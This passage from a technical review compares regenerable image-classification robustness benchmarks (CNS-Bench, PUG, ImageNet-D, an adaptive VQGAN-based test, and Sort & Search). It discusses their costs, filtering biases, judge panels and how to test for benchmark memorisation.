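*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete recent test set that can be regenerated. It covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 image changes: eight styles, such as cartoon and tattoo, and six kinds of bad weather or poor air quality. Unlike ImageNet-D, it controls the strength of each change.

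The strength of each change is controlled by an adapter, a small set of extra weights that steers Stable Diffusion towards a concept such as snow. Multiplying these weights by a larger number gives more snow. The team trained one adapter for each combination of class and change, 1,400 in all. They switched it on only for the last 75% of the steps that turn noise into a picture, so that the object's outline stays roughly the same. Each of 50 random starting points gives a series of six pictures, from no change (strength 0) to a severe one (strength 2.5). A tester can then find the "failure point", the strength at which a model first gets a given picture wrong.

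A new factor isn't necessarily hard for models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 14 changes, with models choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The last row gives the share of pictures in which the class was no longer clearly recognisable, among those that had been fine at strength 0. It comes from a separate set of snow and cartoon pictures that the team labelled before any automatic cleaning.

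| | Strength 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (%) | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2, size L (%) | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |
| ConvNeXt V2, size H (%) | 94 | 93 | 91 | 89 | 84 |
| Class no longer clear (%) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 29 |

CLIP lost only five points at the strongest setting and DINOv2 lost six, so the benchmark left strong models little room to improve when it was released. ImageNet-D's unfiltered pool and the distortions discarded from LAION-C were similarly easy.

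Turning up the strength restores some difficulty without a filter model, but by strength 2.5, more than a quarter of the snow and cartoon pictures no longer clearly showed their object (last row). As with filtering, the number of invalid pictures grows faster than the number of valid pictures that a good model gets wrong.

Dünkel's team filtered the set automatically with four checks. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with a caption, and two use CLIP and DINOv2 to compare it with the unchanged version. The filter removes a picture if two of the four checks flag it. On the hand-labelled pictures, it removed 88% of the bad ones and 12% of the valid ones. A caption check alone removed 90% of the bad ones but 36% of the valid ones, because CLIP scores a hard picture of a fox much like a picture with no fox in it. A poorly designed filter can therefore remove the images that make a benchmark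 difficult.

The cleaning may also favour the models used for it. The team ranked more than 40 classifiers by how much accuracy they lost relative to AlexNet, and the ten best were all CLIP or DINOv2 models or fine-tuned versions of them. Their broad training data could explain this, but so could the checks, which removed pictures in which CLIP and DINOv2 no longer recognised the object. Removing those pictures would favour these models, the opposite of the effect of ImageNet-Hard's filter. Cleaning the same pool with unrelated models would separate the two explanations.

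In a final check, people found that three of 300 randomly chosen pictures did not show their class, which gives the 1% used in the filtering table. With so few pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%. It is also an average over all strengths. If the cleaning works equally well at every strength, about 5% of the snow and cartoon pictures at the strongest setting, where a tester would look for hard ones, would still not show their class.

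### What a new set costs

The PUG team needed about one second to render an image on one V100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. At that rate, all 88,328 PUG: ImageNet images would take about 25 GPU-hours, or 23 minutes on the 64 GPUs the team used. These times don't include getting the 3D objects, which the team bought from the Epic Games store or took from Sketchfab, an online library of 3D models. Adding a camera angle takes almost no extra work, but adding a class requires new objects and someone to place them in the scene.

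Generating CNS-Bench's 420,000 pictures took about 350 GPU-hours, or three seconds each, and training the adapters took about 2,000 more. A fresh set of the same size can reuse the adapters, so it needs only the 350 GPU-hours. Adding a factor takes 100 new adapters and 30,000 pictures, or roughly 170 GPU-hours. These figures are only roughly comparable with the PUG team's because the GPUs differ.

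The published effort for ImageNet-D is human labor. Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each picture, in 1,540 batches of 20. Some places in each batch went to trick questions, so the batches would cover about 2,500 pictures, roughly half of the set. If a worker spent ten seconds on each picture, the judging would take about 86 hours in total. That excludes the students' first selection, whose length the team did not publish.

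CNS-Bench needed far less human work. Fourteen graduate students labelled 2,700 difficult pictures, with two people labelling each one, which was enough to tune and test the automatic cleaning. Generating a second set of pictures wouldn't require repeating that labelling. Checking a sample of 300 pictures is adequate only because the set includes easy pictures as well as hard ones. Keeping only the pictures that a strong model gets wrong would raise the share of bad pictures above 1%, and someone would have to check every picture.

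### A test that adapts to each model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, went further and dropped the fixed set altogether. (This is a different group from the one that made ImageNet-D.) Their procedure makes new pictures for each model it tests:

1. An image generator alters an ordinary test photograph slightly, in the direction that makes the tested model more likely to get it wrong. The team mainly used VQGAN, a network that turns a picture into a compact code and back, and altered the code.
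2. A panel of three other models classifies the altered picture. CLIP, CoCa and a ConvNeXt network from a leaderboard for resistance to malicious changes each have one vote.
3. If the majority still gives the original label, the picture is valid and the program alters it again, up to 50 times. If not, it goes back to the last valid version and stops.

The score is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. ResNet-50 got 30.59% of the altered ImageNet pictures right and 76.26% of the originals, so its score is 40.1%. Swin reached 67.3%, the best of the standard networks.

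The test pictures don't exist until the test begins, so no model can memorise them. Zhang's team used the test to check methods that had done well on ImageNet-C. Training with stylised pictures and adversarial noise had raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.20% to 52.60%, but the network trained this way scored 40.8% on the new test, hardly better than the plain network. The team concluded that such methods fit ImageNet-C instead of the real world. That may be true, but the new test is more like a targeted attack than like fog or blur, and a method can help with those without helping against attacks.

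Models can also learn the recipe. The best ResNet-50 variant, at 68.7%, had trained on pictures altered through a compact code similar to VQGAN's. Training on the team's own generated pictures raised a model's score.

#### Can the test outlast its judges?

The team describes the method as "scoped by the power of the oracle", meaning the panel. It is only partly true that the test ends when models overtake the panel.

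If the tested model is also the only judge of whether an altered image is valid, every image it gets wrong is discarded, and it gets all the remaining images right. Similarly, a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as a panel of judges saturates the test, however weak the panel is.

The test can keep finding failures in a model stronger than its panel of judges if that model has different weaknesses. The alterations target the tested model, while the judges only have to recognise the result, so there may well be pictures that a mediocre panel recognises and an excellent model misses.

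Failures on these images are harder to interpret because the panel sometimes approves a picture that no longer shows its object. The better the tested model, the larger the share of its failures that come from such mistakes. This is the filtering problem again, with the panel's errors as *e*. The procedure also discards every picture the panel can't recognise, so the test can't show when a better model would have recognised them.

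The published results don't test this. The main comparisons cover networks trained on ImageNet, with clean accuracies between 76% and 82%, and none is an image-text model. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder nearly match the ImageNet accuracy that Google reported for CoCa, the panel's strongest judge. The panel probably used an open reimplementation of CoCa, which may be weaker than the unreleased original. So today's image-text models are roughly level with the strongest judge and may be ahead of it.

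Replacing the panel would help, and Zhang's team notes that people could judge instead. Older models would then need retesting, because their scores depend on the old panel. Testing one model may take up to 2.5 million alterations (50 for each of 50,000 photographs), and each needs a verdict. The procedure also needs access to the tested model's internals to find which alteration will hurt its performance, so it can't run on models such as GPT-4o that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers. The team suggests making a static set from the altered pictures, since they also fool other models to a reasonable extent, but that would again be a fixed benchmark.

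### Pools that keep growing

Adding new images to a benchmark while keeping the old ones avoids the break between versions. Prabhu and colleagues did this with two pools of images. The ImageNet pool has 1.98 million images from 43 kinds of source, including the standard ImageNet variants, search-engine photographs and diffusion-generated images. The other has 1.69 million small images for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, an older dataset. Running all their models on both pools would take about 180 GPU-days, which their Sort & Search method cuts to five GPU-hours.

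The team first ranks the images by how many models with known results on the whole pool get each one right, using 50 models for ImageNet. To score a new model, it runs the model on a small sample spread evenly from the easiest image to the hardest. About 2,000 images are enough. Going from easy to hard, the program adds 1 for each right answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one, then sets a cutoff where the running total peaks. It assumes that the model gets every image before the cutoff right and every image after it wrong.

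Suppose the answers on a sample of eight pictures are right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The running total is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2. It first peaks at the fifth picture, so the estimated accuracy is 5/8, which is also the true accuracy. But the method is wrong about the third and seventh pictures.

Real models behave similarly. After sampling 100 pictures, the method mispredicts 15% to 17% of the individual answers. Sampling more than about 1,000 brings almost no further improvement, because the remaining errors come from differences in which pictures are hard for each model. A single ranking works because the 167 ImageNet models in the team's data all agreed with one another to some extent.

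The single difficulty ranking is a weakness when a new kind of model arrives. A ranking based on ordinary classifiers would put drawings at the hard end, although CLIP does well on them, so the method would misjudge which pictures CLIP gets right and possibly how many. Prabhu's team worked with trained classifiers and left image-text and language models for later work, so the method is unproven on the models that matter most for saturation.

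Scoring models with less computation also doesn't keep a pool difficult. If someone adds 10,000 very hard pictures to 1.98 million, no model's overall accuracy can fall by more than about half a percentage point. Reporting accuracy on the hardest tenth of the ranking would be more informative, but pictures with wrong labels also collect there. Prabhu and colleagues describe finding and labelling hard pictures as an open problem outside their study. Their method does reduce the computation needed to add pictures. On the CIFAR-10 pool, running a new picture through 64 of the 31,250 models was enough to predict the other models' answers with an error below 15%.

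### Has anyone regenerated a set and scored it again?

PUG, ImageNet-D and CNS-Bench each present their pipelines as easy to extend, but none reports making a second version and scoring the same models on both. The claim that image benchmarks last longer if they can be regenerated is therefore untested.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing regeneration, by accident. They repeated the test on seven ResNet-50 variants with five image generators. ResNet-50's score ranged from 39.7% to 42.4% across generators, and the same two variants ranked highest every time. One of the five generators seems to be VQGAN, which also produced the main results, so the same test apparently ran twice. All seven scores were 1.4 to 2.0 points higher in one run than the other, and the order changed only among variants that were nearly tied. If this reflects ordinary variation between runs, regenerating the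 images changes rankings little, but a two-point rise on a fresh set would not be evidence of progress. The models were old and the runs were presumably close together in time, so the results can't show whether fresh images reveal memorisation.

This question has received more attention in work on multimodal language models than in image classification. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) alters the images and questions in existing visual question-answering tests, uses a judge module, and controls the difficulty of the variants. It reports that the variants overlap much less with training data than the originals do. This supports using new images to guard against contamination, but it doesn't show that scores on the variants take longer to reach the ceiling. The judge module also raises the same doubts as Zhang's panel. *DynT2I-Eval*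 (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators by drawing new prompts at four levels of difficulty.

A second CNS-Bench would be a feasible way to test directly whether classifiers have memorised the first. Dünkel's team used random seeds 1 to 50 for each combination of class and change, so the new set could use seeds 51 to 100 with the same adapters and cleaning. Generating the images would take about 350 GPU-hours, and scoring all the models took the team about 1,000. Models from before July 2025 can't have trained on the published images, so their scores on both sets would show how much the sets differ in difficulty. Any extra drop in accuracy on the new set among later models would be a sign of memorisation.
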